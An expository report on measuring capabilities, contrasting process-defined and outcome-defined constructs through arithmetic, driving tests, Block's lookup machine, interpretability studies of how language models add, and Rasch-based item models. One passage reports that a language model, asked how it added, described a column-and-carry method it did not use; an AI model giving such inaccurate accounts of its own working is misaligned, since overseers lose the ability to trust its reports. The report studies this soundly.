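# Process-defined and outcome-defined constructs in the measurement of capabilities

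## Defining a capability by its result or by how the result is reached

Teachers, psychologists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use tests to find out what a person or a machine can do. A test result can support a claim about what the test-taker achieves, such as answering a certain kind of question correctly, or about how the test-taker achieves it, such as working out the answers by a certain method. An outcome-defined construct is an ability to achieve results, and a process-defined construct is an ability to reach results by a certain kind of procedure.

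Mostly the same schoolchildren count as able to add whether we define addition by its result or by its method, because most children who add reliably learned much the same method. The two definitions lead to different conclusions when a test-taker reaches the answer another way. This happens occasionally with people, and we can't rule it out for AI models, which learn and compute very differently from schoolchildren.

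### The vocabulary of testing

An item is one question or task on a test. A score is a number the test produces, and the simplest kind, the raw score, is often a count of right answers. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, defines a construct as the "concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure". Reading ability and spatial ability are both constructs. Examiners can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from what a person writes on the test.

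Validity concerns whether an inference from test scores is sound. NCME defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of the scores for a given use. By this definition, the same test can be valid under one interpretation and invalid under another, though some theorists hold that validity is a property of the test itself.

A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", their word for the construct. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, so an answer counts only if it is identical to the stored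 one. In ordinary English, "reasoning" means a way of arriving at an answer, but exact match scores only the answer. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score.

### Two definitions of being able to add

On an outcome definition, a system can add two two-digit numbers if it nearly always gives the right sum under stated conditions, such as a minute per sum with pencil and paper. Whoever writes the definition needs to specify only the range of tasks, what counts as success, the conditions, and how often the system must succeed.

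Machine-learning researchers sometimes write such definitions out formally. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, a capability is present in a model M when

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P_M}\left[m(M; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

Here Q is a range of queries, P_M is a range of wordings for those queries, m is the model M's score on one query in one wording, and τ is a baseline. The average score must be significantly above the baseline and remain so under small changes in phrasing. For addition, m would be 1 for a correct sum and 0 for an incorrect one. The formula has no term for how M arrives at its answer.

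Averaging across items matters because an outcome definition concerns a steady pattern of results, and one item is weak evidence of a pattern. A model can miss an item because the wording was ambiguous or because the scoring software misread its answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines a capability as a regularity across groups of similar items.

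Under a process definition, a system can add if it works column by column and carries. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, giving 85. A careful author would also say which features of the procedure are essential, such as whether the carry must be written down or whether a system may work on both columns at once. It is hard to decide how closely a system must match the procedure, and also hard to find out how language models add.

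A machine that stores all 8,100 sums of two whole numbers from 10 to 99 and looks up the one it needs satisfies the outcome definition perfectly and the process definition not at all. A shopkeeper who turns 47 + 38 into 47 + 40 − 2 also satisfies only the outcome definition, though less perfectly. Conversely, a pupil may carry faultlessly but believe that 7 + 8 is 14, and so answer 84. Whether she has the process-defined ability depends on how much success the definition requires. Most definitions would require some, since otherwise a child who followed the steps but got every answer wrong would count as able to add.

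A pupil who adds in columns but always forgets to carry fails both definitions of being able to add. She answers 75 to 47 + 38. She correctly answers 42 + 36 and every other sum whose units digits total nine or less, which make up 55% of all additions of two two-digit numbers. She would get full marks on a test made up only of such sums. That is a sampling fault, and it matters as much if the capability is defined by its result as if it is defined by method.

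### Traits and process models

Kane and Mislevy, two theorists of educational testing, draw the psychometric distinction closest to this one in *Validating Score Interpretations Based on Response Processes* (2017), a chapter in Ercikan and Pellegrino's *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments*.

In what Kane and Mislevy call a process-model interpretation, researchers write down an explicit model of how people perform a task, fit it to test-takers' responses, and interpret the scores as values of the model's parameters. Their example is two-digit addition, with parameters for single-digit addition and for handling carries. In a simplified version, each pupil has a probability s of getting a single-digit sum right and a probability c of handling a carry right. If errors are independent, the pupil gets 42 + 36 right with probability s² and 47 + 38 right with probability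 s²c. On a test where half the items need a carry, a pupil with s = 0.99 and c = 0.40 and a pupil with s = 0.84 and c = 0.95 can both expect to score about 69%. A teacher could tell from the parameters, but not from the total scores, that the first pupil needs lessons in carrying and the second needs practice with single-digit sums.

Models of this type can be very detailed. Kane and Mislevy cite a tutoring program for the programming language LISP whose designers represented competence as 325 if-then rules, plus about 500 "buggy" rules to interpret students' mistakes. This much detail is feasible only where the tasks are narrow enough for one model to cover them all.

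In a trait interpretation, testers treat the score as a measure of a disposition to perform in some way across a range of situations. The tasks that require the trait define it. Literacy, for example, is the ability to make sense of various kinds of printed material in various ways. No single process model covers everything a literate person does with print, so testers sample tasks from the domain and treat the score as expected performance across it. *Validity From the Perspective of Model-Based Reasoning* (Mislevy, 2009) calls such trait variables "absurd over-simplifications" that nonetheless work for a wide range of purposes. It proposes treating them as summaries of patterns in behaviour, which brings them close to outcome-defined constructs.

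Traits are only roughly outcome-defined and process models only roughly process-defined, and the mismatch is mainly with traits. Kane and Mislevy define a trait both as expected performance over a domain and as the competencies that produce the performance. The second part of the definition brings in assumptions about how people do the tasks. In a reading test, word recognition and the use of syntax are appropriate processes, while answering from prior knowledge of the subject is not. If a keen birdwatcher correctly answers every question on a passage about herons without reading it, she passes on a bare outcome definition ("answers questions on this passage correctly"), but her score is compromised as a measure of the trait.

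For the same reason, evidence about response processes, the steps and strategies test-takers use to answer an item, bears on both interpretations. Researchers collect it by having people think aloud, tracking their eye movements or timing their responses. If two groups of pupils solve the same items by different strategies, then on Kane and Mislevy's account their scores may not support the same trait interpretation, even where the totals agree. Ercikan and Pellegrino single this out as the chapter's important point, because testers might tacitly assume that process data matter only to people modelling processes.

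Breadth is the other complication. Kane and Mislevy put their two interpretations at the ends of a continuum, with narrow tasks and fine-grained models at one end and wide domains and general competencies at the other. But how broad a construct is and whether its definition mentions a method are separate matters, and all four combinations exist:

| | Outcome-defined | Process-defined |
|---|---|---|
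| **Narrow** | Gives the right sum of two two-digit numbers | Adds two-digit numbers column by column and carries |
| **Broad** | Answers questions about unfamiliar texts correctly | Answers such questions by reading the text, without drawing on prior knowledge |

Process-model interpretations are at the top right. Trait interpretations are in the bottom row, nearer the left than the right. Kane and Mislevy would allow trait interpretations to move along that row as researchers learn more about how people do the tasks.

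### A driving test, a proof and a memory test

The British driving test defines competence partly by process, even though the outcome the public wants is drivers who don't hit things. In its *Guide to assessment and marking*, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency tells examiners that "the outcome must first be defined" and that any deviation from it can count as a fault. But its example of a defined outcome is a routine in which the candidate should check the mirrors, signal, and then manoeuvre at every junction or hazard. A candidate who makes a significant change of direction without using the exterior mirror commits a serious fault, and one serious fault fails the test. Actual danger is a separate, more serious category, so a candidate can fail without having endangered anybody.

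DVSA is relaxed about other points of technique. It lists turning the wheel while the car is stationary among the things not worth recording. Examiners will also normally not record letting the wheel spin through the hands if the driver keeps control, according to *explaining more about the top 10 driving test faults our webinar recap* (2024) on DVSA's Despatch blog.

The word "outcome" in the guide therefore doesn't settle whether the construct is defined by process or by outcome. A missed mirror check is itself the failure if the construct is driving by the approved routine, but only evidence of one if the construct is driving safely on whatever roads the candidate later meets. The examiner needs such evidence because one short drive offers few chances to crash, and he can use the missed check to judge how she might drive when he isn't there. An examiner holds an outcome definition if he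 would pass a candidate who never looks in the mirrors but knows just as reliably by some other means what is behind her. I think the guide favours an outcome definition, because it describes a serious fault as one that is "potentially dangerous" or breaks the law, though it doesn't discuss such a candidate.

Marks for method usually score a more detailed result, and they reveal the process behind it only if the written steps are the ones the candidate actually took. A proof examination, for example, seems to define the capability by process, because candidates are told that the theorem is true and earn their marks for the method. But the examiner still marks a finished text, and NCME lists mathematical proofs, along with essays and diagrams, among the responses that test-takers construct for themselves. A student who has memorised Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, without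 understanding it, can write it out and earn every mark. If the construct is "produces valid proofs", she deserves those marks, at least for that theorem. If it is "finds proofs by working out what follows from what", the examiner can't tell from her script whether she has that capability, and would do better to set a theorem she has never seen. The same caution applies when AI models write out their working, which may not faithfully reflect the computation inside the model, according to *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026).

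Suppose a man in a memory test hears twenty words and, an hour later, recites them all by reading them off a card in his sleeve. Under a process definition, where remembering means retrieving what one has stored in one's own head, he has not shown that he remembers any of them. Under an outcome definition, whether he passes depends on the conditions. If the definition is only "reproduces the list after an hour", he passes. If it includes "without notes", his score doesn't count because he broke a condition, but the definition still doesn't specify how an honest candidate's memory must work. Such conditions are common and need not be strict. DVSA's eyesight test, for example, lets candidates wear glasses. The report later discusses how far a tester can restrict the permitted means before an outcome definition becomes a process definition.

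Developers routinely connect AI models to external stores of text. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) define memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time. They recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, but concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

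### One name for two constructs

"Memory" on a score report could thus refer to either construct, and so could "reasoning", "addition" and "driving". Burnell and colleagues are unusually open about their choice. Their ten faculties have names from cognitive psychology, such as attention and executive functions, but they say the list concerns "what the system is able to accomplish not on how it does so". Yet they define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences "by applying logical principles". Read literally, that phrase is about method. A system that reached valid conclusions some other way would have the faculty under their general policy but not under this definition. The phrase may be only a loose gloss that the policy should override, but a reader who saw only the definition couldn't know that.

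Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark articles they reviewed defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned phenomena with many possible definitions or no clear one. Where a field has no agreed definition, they suggest that authors at least say what the phenomenon is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. This is sensible advice, and it adds a condition about process to the definition. An exact-match score cannot test that condition, because a correct answer scores the same whether or not the model produced it from memory.

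Readers also can't rely on a benchmark's label to identify what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Rankings on benchmarks assigned the same concept, such as knowledge or reasoning, agreed no more closely than rankings on benchmarks assigned different concepts. This counts against treating a shared name as evidence of a shared construct, though the result might be because strong models tend to be strong at everything. Agreement between rankings also can't show whether any of the benchmarks measures a process.

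Kane and Mislevy recommend that testers validate a test by first stating the proposed interpretation of its scores as explicitly as possible, then identifying the most questionable assumptions and testing those. This helps prevent disputes in which people define the capability only after seeing the score. An enthusiast can then interpret right answers as evidence of reasoning, a sceptic can reply that real reasoning requires a procedure that the test didn't measure, and neither has to say in advance what result would change their mind.

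## When two systems count as using the same process

A process definition names a kind of procedure, so anyone who applies it has to decide how similar two procedures must be to count as the same kind. Suppose two pupils add 47 and 38 in columns, but one recalls that 7 + 8 is 15 while the other counts up from 7 on her fingers. A teacher who wants to know whether they can carry will say they use the same method, while a psychologist who studies how children learn number facts will say they don't. Both can be right, because they describe the pupils at different levels of detail.

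### Levels of description

Cognitive scientists have two standard ways of marking these levels, and *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) draws on both. David Marr, who studied vision, separated what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical device that runs the algorithm. The most abstract level, the computational level, has a confusing name because it concerns only which output goes with which input. The column adder, the shopkeeper who turns 47 + 38 into 47 + 40 − 2, and the machine with a table of 8,100 sums match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. A computer program that adds in columns and a pupil who does so with a pencil match at both levels but differ in hardware.

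Zenon Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, so that the same input always leads to the same output. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, which means the same stock of basic operations. Strong equivalence therefore has to be judged at the level of those operations. The two pupils follow the same algorithm when their work is described column by column, but at the level of basic operations one recalls a stored sum where the other counts up eight times, so they are not strongly equivalent.

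If every item has one right answer, any two systems that always succeed give the same answers, so they are weakly equivalent on those items. An outcome definition requires nothing more. Process definitions require more, but usually much less than strong equivalence. For example, "adds column by column and carries" specifies the coarse steps of an algorithm but not the architecture that runs it.

### Block's conversation machine

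The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known argument that weak equivalence is not enough for intelligence, by which Block means having thought or reason at all. He argues against a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

1. Suppose that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.
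2. There are only finitely many sequences of sentences that people can type in an hour.
3. A very large team could therefore, in principle, list every sequence in which one party's contributions are all sensible.
4. A simple machine could converse from this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.
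5. This machine has the capacity described in step 1.
6. The machine is not intelligent. Any clever reply it gives is one that a programmer thought of beforehand.
7. So the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. He defends step 6 with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing White against one and Black against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. His play is brilliant, but it gives us no reason to think he is any good at chess.

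An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test needs about a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long such a machine could last. If conversation carries β bits of information per second, there are roughly 2^(βt) different conversations of t seconds. A store of radius r and density α holds about αr³ bits, so the longest conversation it can cover is

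$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

Shieber takes β to be about 16.7 bits per second, from 200 words a minute at five bits a word. The time a store lasts grows only with the logarithm of its size, so a bigger store hardly helps. With one bit in every Planck volume, a very generous assumption, a store the size of the universe would last 37 seconds, and one ten times as wide would last less than a second longer. The machine also can't fetch its replies faster than light, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would run out in under six seconds.

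Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This reply works against a definition of intelligence, but not against the view that good conversation is evidence of intelligence in the actual world. According to McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), Copeland and Proudfoot read Turing as making only that more modest claim. Shieber likewise argues that the test can reveal the extra conditions that intelligence requires. By his figures, half a minute of good conversation rules out pure lookup. Results can therefore be evidence about process, at least when the range of possible questions is vast and the tester knows roughly how much the system can store.

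Block points out that most people in a long Turing test would get bored and ramble, and he suggests that a modest store of conversations plus some keyword tricks might do as well as they would. One could amend a behavioral definition of intelligence to require that the system avoid an explosion of search, a suggestion Block credits to Daniel Dennett. Block replies that anyone who makes this amendment concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the internal processing.

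McDermott argues against step 6. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. An automatic optimiser could, in principle, replace more and more of its computation with stored results until only a table was left. Nobody would have thought up the replies in advance. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program. Block would disagree. He says in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. They disagree partly about whether preparing a table is part of the process behind its answers. Anyone writing a process definition for language models has to settle a similar question about training, because most of it happens before a user types anything.

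Even if Block's argument is sound, it shows only that some processes are incompatible with intelligence, as he himself insists. He imagines Martians who trade with us, make films we enjoy and contribute to our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He says that his machine lacks "richness" of processing and admits that he can't say much about what that is. A tester can therefore cite Block to support a definition that excludes retrieving whole answers from a store, but she needs a different argument to require carrying or any other human method.

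### How language models add

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older language models, adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that respond to some recognisable property of the text. By following how these features affected one another, they found two parallel pathways. One works with rough sizes, and its features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works with last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The two pathways' results combine to give 95.

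In idealised form, this works without a carry because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so only the right one is within five of a close enough estimate. If the estimate is 92, the answer is 95, which is three away, rather than 85, which is seven away. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, apparently because it had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

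The last-digit feature is also active where there is no plus sign. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's founding. The feature for 6 and 9 is active there, and the model predicts 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the answer, and that the model doesn't simply retrieve "36 + 59 = 95" as a stored sentence.

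At the computational level, the model adds, at least on sums that it gets right. It doesn't use the school algorithm, so it fails the process definition "adds column by column and carries". If the author of the definition cares mainly about ruling out memorised answers, she could use a looser definition, which requires a system to construct each sum from separate facts about the two numbers. The model satisfies that definition and the table of 8,100 sums doesn't. The model's pathways consist partly of small lookup tables, but every adder has to look something up eventually, and most schoolchildren have also memorised single-digit sums such as 7 + 8 = 15. A system meets the looser definition if it can combine a few stored facts to answer many different sums.

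The difference in algorithm might also affect which mistakes a system makes. A pupil who forgets to carry gives answers that are ten too low, and only on sums that need a carry. A system that combined a correct last digit with a bad estimate could give answers that are ten too high or ten too low, even on sums that need no carry, such as 42 + 36. A test could then distinguish between the two only if it recorded the wrong answers and not just the number of right ones.

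Other researchers describe the mechanism geometrically. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that each represents a number as a point on a generalised helix. The coordinates of the number a come from

$$B(a) = \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right)$$

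where each T is the period of a circle. On a circle with a period of ten, 36 is at the 6 and 59 is at the 9, as on a clock with ten hours. Adding the two angles leads past the top of the clock to 5, the last digit of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b in this way, and they call the procedure the Clock algorithm. In the model they examined most closely, layers 14 to 18 build the new helix and layers 19 to 27 mostly read the answer from it.

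Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation causally by replacing the model's internal state with the fitted helix and checking how well the model still favoured the right answer. The helix did better than the alternative curves they tried, though a set of circles without the linear term came close. The evidence for the algorithm is less direct. They treat the presence of a helix for a + b as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm, but a network could also reach the right point on the helix by looking up pairs of digits.

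It is therefore hard to say whether even two language models add by the same process. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that some layers in the models studied mainly approximate the size of the sum, while others work out properties such as whether it is odd or even. That closely resembles the division in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Yet a ten-hour clock and a table of last digits are different algorithms that give the same answer for every pair of digits. Some of the disagreement may come from the researchers' tools. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, which concerns how the older model GPT-2 compares numbers, reports hints that the circuit-tracing tool breaks a mechanism into different parts from those earlier researchers had identified.

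Tasks that look unrelated can also involve the same process. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, the language model Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting 14 to February. Many people would count through the months or picture a calendar. These people and the model do the same thing at the computational level, but at the algorithmic level the model's method is closer to the one it uses for arithmetic than to theirs.

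Weak equivalence also depends on the range of inputs. To write the first digit of 346 + 257, a system that works from left to right must determine whether the tens column will carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so the column carries only because the units do, and the answer is 603. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that the models it tested looked only one digit ahead and failed on just those sums where carries cascade like this. Such a model could match a careful pupil perfectly on the remaining sums, so a tester who used only those would have no reason to suspect a difference in process.

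### Richardson's seven features

Richardson and colleagues think that Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is too strict for comparing brains with computers, and that weak equivalence is too lax. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for an intermediate standard, which two systems meet to the extent that their activity shares seven features, whatever algorithm or material produces it. They hold that intelligence consists in this activity of attempting, failing and revising, so they explicitly define it by process.

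Their main illustration of the lowest grade is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in tasks outside its training data better than models designed for those tasks do. But it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading. The people had read the instructions and presumably acted on them, so Centaur must be relying at least partly on something else, perhaps regularities in the choices themselves. Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to human cognition.

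That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is about outputs. The instructions are part of the input. If people would change their choices when the instructions change and Centaur wouldn't, the two aren't even weakly equivalent once the range of inputs includes altered instructions. The experimenters learned something about process by widening the range of inputs, without needing the seven features. A tester could do the same by adding sums with cascading carries to a test.

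The features matter more to the proposed "process audits", which score a solver's behaviour throughout a task. An auditor might give a person and a machine a badly posed problem and see whether they notice, or introduce new information halfway through and see whether they change their approach. The table lists the features, with Richardson and colleagues' biological examples and verdicts on current AI systems.

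| Feature | Biological example | Verdict on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Scout bees sample alternative nest sites | Carried out, for example by generating many answers and discarding weak ones |
| Returning to the work over time | Trails and foraging histories build up | Only displayed, because earlier work survives in files or notes |
| Engagement with uncertainty | A quorum threshold delays commitment | Only displayed, because systems treat not knowing as a reason not to answer |
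| Feedback from the material | Slime mould reinforces productive paths | Carried out by agents that revise their plans when a tool reports an error |
| Deciding what is worthwhile | Selection pressures define a good site | At most displayed, because a person sets the objective |
| Accountability to others | Scouts inhibit one another's signals | At most displayed, because debating agents change their answers mainly through agreement |
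| Being changed by the work | Colonies adapt | At most displayed in deployed systems, whose parameters usually stay fixed between releases |

Richardson and colleagues say that the features provide a common standard for people, animals and machines. This is true in one respect, because none of the features requires neurons or a particular algorithm, and an auditor can score all of them from behaviour. Richardson and colleagues also mean the biological examples literally, as instances of the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision.

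But three of the verdicts on machines seem to apply a stricter rule than the examples do. Ants count as returning to the work over time because of their trails, even though the trails lie on the ground, while an AI agent's notes don't qualify it because the solver itself must carry its earlier work forward. Bees get credit for deciding what is worthwhile even though natural selection sets what counts as a good nest site, but an AI agent gets none for pursuing an objective that a person has set. The audit also requires debating agents to argue about how to frame the problem, which bees don't do when they inhibit rival scouts until the swarm commits to a site.

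A defender could say that the solver in these examples is the whole colony together with its trails, or the species over its evolutionary history. That is a fair way to describe a colony, but by the same reasoning the solver in the machine case could be the model together with its files, or together with the people who train it. Some of the verdicts would then have to change. Burnell and colleagues already recommend evaluating AI systems together with their built-in tools.

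The features also fit some human abilities much better than others. They describe a scientist's months on a problem or a painter's discarded studies well, but hardly apply to a competent adult adding 47 and 38, who makes no failed attempts, doesn't reframe the problem and is accountable to nobody. The table of 8,100 sums also lacks these features, so an audit of that task alone would find little difference between the adult and the table, although their algorithms are clearly different. Strong equivalence in this sense is a standard for inquiry, and a tester who wants to exclude lookup from a test of addition still has to specify which algorithm she means.

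## Construct representation and nomothetic span

Once a tester has decided which procedure she wants to measure, she still needs evidence that test-takers follow it. She can look for it in a table of results, with one row for each pupil and one column for each item, since she can't trace the circuits in a pupil's head as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. She can compare the columns to learn why some items are harder than others, or the rows to learn what else the high scorers are good at.

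In a 1983 article in *Psychological Bulletin*, Susan Embretson, who has also published as Whitely, separated research on construct representation from research on nomothetic span. Construct representation refers to the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer test items. Nomothetic span is the pattern of correlations, across test-takers, between scores on the test and other measures. It overlaps with the older idea of a nomological network, the expected relations that give a construct its meaning. But in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, Embretson adds that the correlations should be predictable from the processes people use to answer the items.

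A process definition makes a claim about construct representation, but an outcome definition does not make a corresponding claim about nomothetic span. A pupil can meet the outcome definition of adding even if her score does not predict how well she reads or does geometry. Correlations matter to an outcome definition only indirectly, for example when a tester wants to know whether pupils who succeed on the sampled items also tend to succeed on the rest of the domain.

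### Predicting which items are hard

Researchers who study construct representation change a feature of the items and see whether difficulty or response time changes as their theory predicts. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, also count eye tracking and mathematical models of performance as suitable evidence. They note that such studies used to be more typical of experimental psychology than of test validation.

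Many intelligence tests include matrix problems, in which the test-taker sees a grid of figures with one gap and chooses the figure that completes the pattern. In one of Embretson's examples, an X changes in width across the rows and in boldness down the columns, while each of three outer shapes appears once in every row and column. Carpenter, Just and Shell proposed in 1990 that finding more rules puts more load on working memory, and that abstract rules require a separate capacity for abstraction. Under this theory, a test designer who leaves out the abstract rules should get a test that measures working memory without abstraction and correlates with fewer other tests.

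To check such a theory, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how able the people were who happened to take the test. The Rasch model supplies one, provided that it fits the data. It gives the probability that person v answers item i correctly as

$$P(X_{vi} = 1) = \frac{e^{\theta_v - \sigma_i}}{1 + e^{\theta_v - \sigma_i}}$$

where θ is the person's ability and σ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the person has an even chance. When her ability is one unit above the difficulty, her chance is 73%, and when it is one unit below, 27%. Only the difference matters, so an item that is harder than another for one person is harder for everybody.

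The linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, breaks the difficulty into parts. Fischer traces it to the idea that an item's difficulty depends on the difficulty of the mental operations it involves. In symbols,

$$\sigma_i = \sum_j q_{ij}\,\eta_j$$

Here q is the number of times item i requires operation j, according to the researchers' theory, and η is the difficulty that each use of the operation adds. The researchers specify every q before the analysis and estimate the η values from people's answers. Anderson et al. (2022) applied the model to arithmetic with numbers up to 100. They coded each item for the type of operation, the number of digits in the second number, and whether the calculation crosses a ten, as in 47 + 38 but not 42 + 36.

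If the theory is right, item difficulties calculated from the operations should match those that the Rasch model estimates separately for each item. Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, describe Fischer's first application, a calculus test with 29 items and eight operations, such as the product rule and the differentiation of sines. Six of the eight operations added significantly to difficulty, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.87. This correlation is good but less impressive than it looks, because eight meaningless codings of 29 items would reach roughly 0.5 by chance.

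A demand that predicts an item's difficulty may not belong to the construct the test is meant to measure. When Kubinger modelled a university statistics exam, the statistical operations alone didn't explain the items' difficulties well enough. His model fitted as well as the Rasch model only after he accounted for features such as an item's position in the booklet and the length of its text. Embretson and Wetzel studied multiple-choice questions about paragraphs and found that deciding among the options affected difficulty more than the text did. They concluded that the items measure reasoning as well as verbal ability.

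The model also assumes that the same operations are equally difficult for everyone. Baghaei and Kubinger say that the Rasch model must fit before researchers apply Fischer's model, and they relay a suggestion to first delete the people and items that don't fit, which removes people who use alternative strategies. This makes the estimates cleaner, but it also removes evidence that a researcher would need to find out which strategies people use.

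### Equal totals from different demands

An invented example shows what can go wrong. In each item of a folding test, the test-taker sees a flat pattern with markings and picks which of several boxes it would make. Some items need a large mental rotation, and some have markings that are hard to describe. Ann imagines folding the pattern, so a large rotation adds two units to an item's difficulty for her, and hard-to-describe markings add nothing. Ben describes the pattern to himself ("the star is next to the stripe"), so hard-to-describe markings add two units for him, and rotation adds nothing. Both have an ability of 1, and the easiest items have a difficulty of 0. The table gives each person's expected number of correct answers under the Rasch model.

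| Ten items of each kind | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation, easy to name | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Large rotation, easy to name | 2.7 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Small rotation, hard to name | 7.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Large rotation, hard to name | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Total out of 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Ann and Ben have the same total but opposite demand weights. If the tester gave every item hard-to-name markings, Ann's expected score would still be 20, but Ben's would be about 11.

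Suppose that half the people tested are like Ann and half are like Ben, and the tester fits a single linear logistic model to all of them. The averages in the last column are exactly what the model predicts for people with an ability of 1 when each demand adds one unit of difficulty. The model would reproduce the item difficulties perfectly but would not correctly describe anyone tested. Checking the Rasch model first, as Baghaei and Kubinger do by comparing the item difficulties for high and low scorers, might not reveal the problem, because both groups would contain the same mix of folders and describers. The tester would do better to look at which items the same people tend to get right, or to estimate the weights separately for each strategy she suspects.

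### Embretson's two folding tests

A tester can also write items that the unwanted strategy can't solve. In *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer*, Embretson (1996) compared two real folding tests to see whether doing so changes what a test correlates with. The Space Relations Test of the Differential Aptitude Battery (DAT-S) allows verbal strategies, because many of its wrong options have features that visibly don't match the flat pattern, and a test-taker can reject them by checking one feature at a time. For her own Spatial Learning Ability Test (SLAT), she wrote wrong options that feature matching can't rule out and set the difficulty by varying the amount of rotation and folding.

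Embretson's participants were 209 undergraduates on an introductory psychology course. She randomly assigned them to begin with either the SLAT or the DAT-S, because someone who had taken one might carry a strategy over to the other. They then took eight reference tests, four spatial and four verbal. In one verbal test, deciphering languages, people translate symbols into words to evaluate simple sentences. She used it to measure linguistic coding, the ability to put visual material into words. After she trimmed scores more than three standard deviations from the mean, 97 students remained in the SLAT group and 90 in the DAT-S group. The groups didn't differ significantly on the reference tests.

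If the SLAT blocks verbal strategies, its scores should correlate less with the deciphering test than DAT-S scores do. The SLAT's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44 against 0.41, but the difference is far too small to mean anything in groups of this size. With the other three verbal tests, the SLAT correlated at 0.21, 0.21 and 0.36 and the DAT-S at 0.32, 0.23 and 0.35, so only the first correlation was lower for the SLAT by more than 0.02.

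Embretson's conclusion rests instead on factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved factors. A test's loading on a factor is the weight of that factor in its scores. In her preferred model, each spatial test may load on linguistic coding as well as on a spatial factor. Removing the linguistic loadings made the fit significantly worse, lowering an index on which 1 is a perfect fit from 0.96 to 0.91. The SLAT's loading on linguistic coding was 0.33 and the DAT-S's was 0.52. Their loadings on spatial visualization, the factor for complex mental manipulation, were 0.74 and 0.68.

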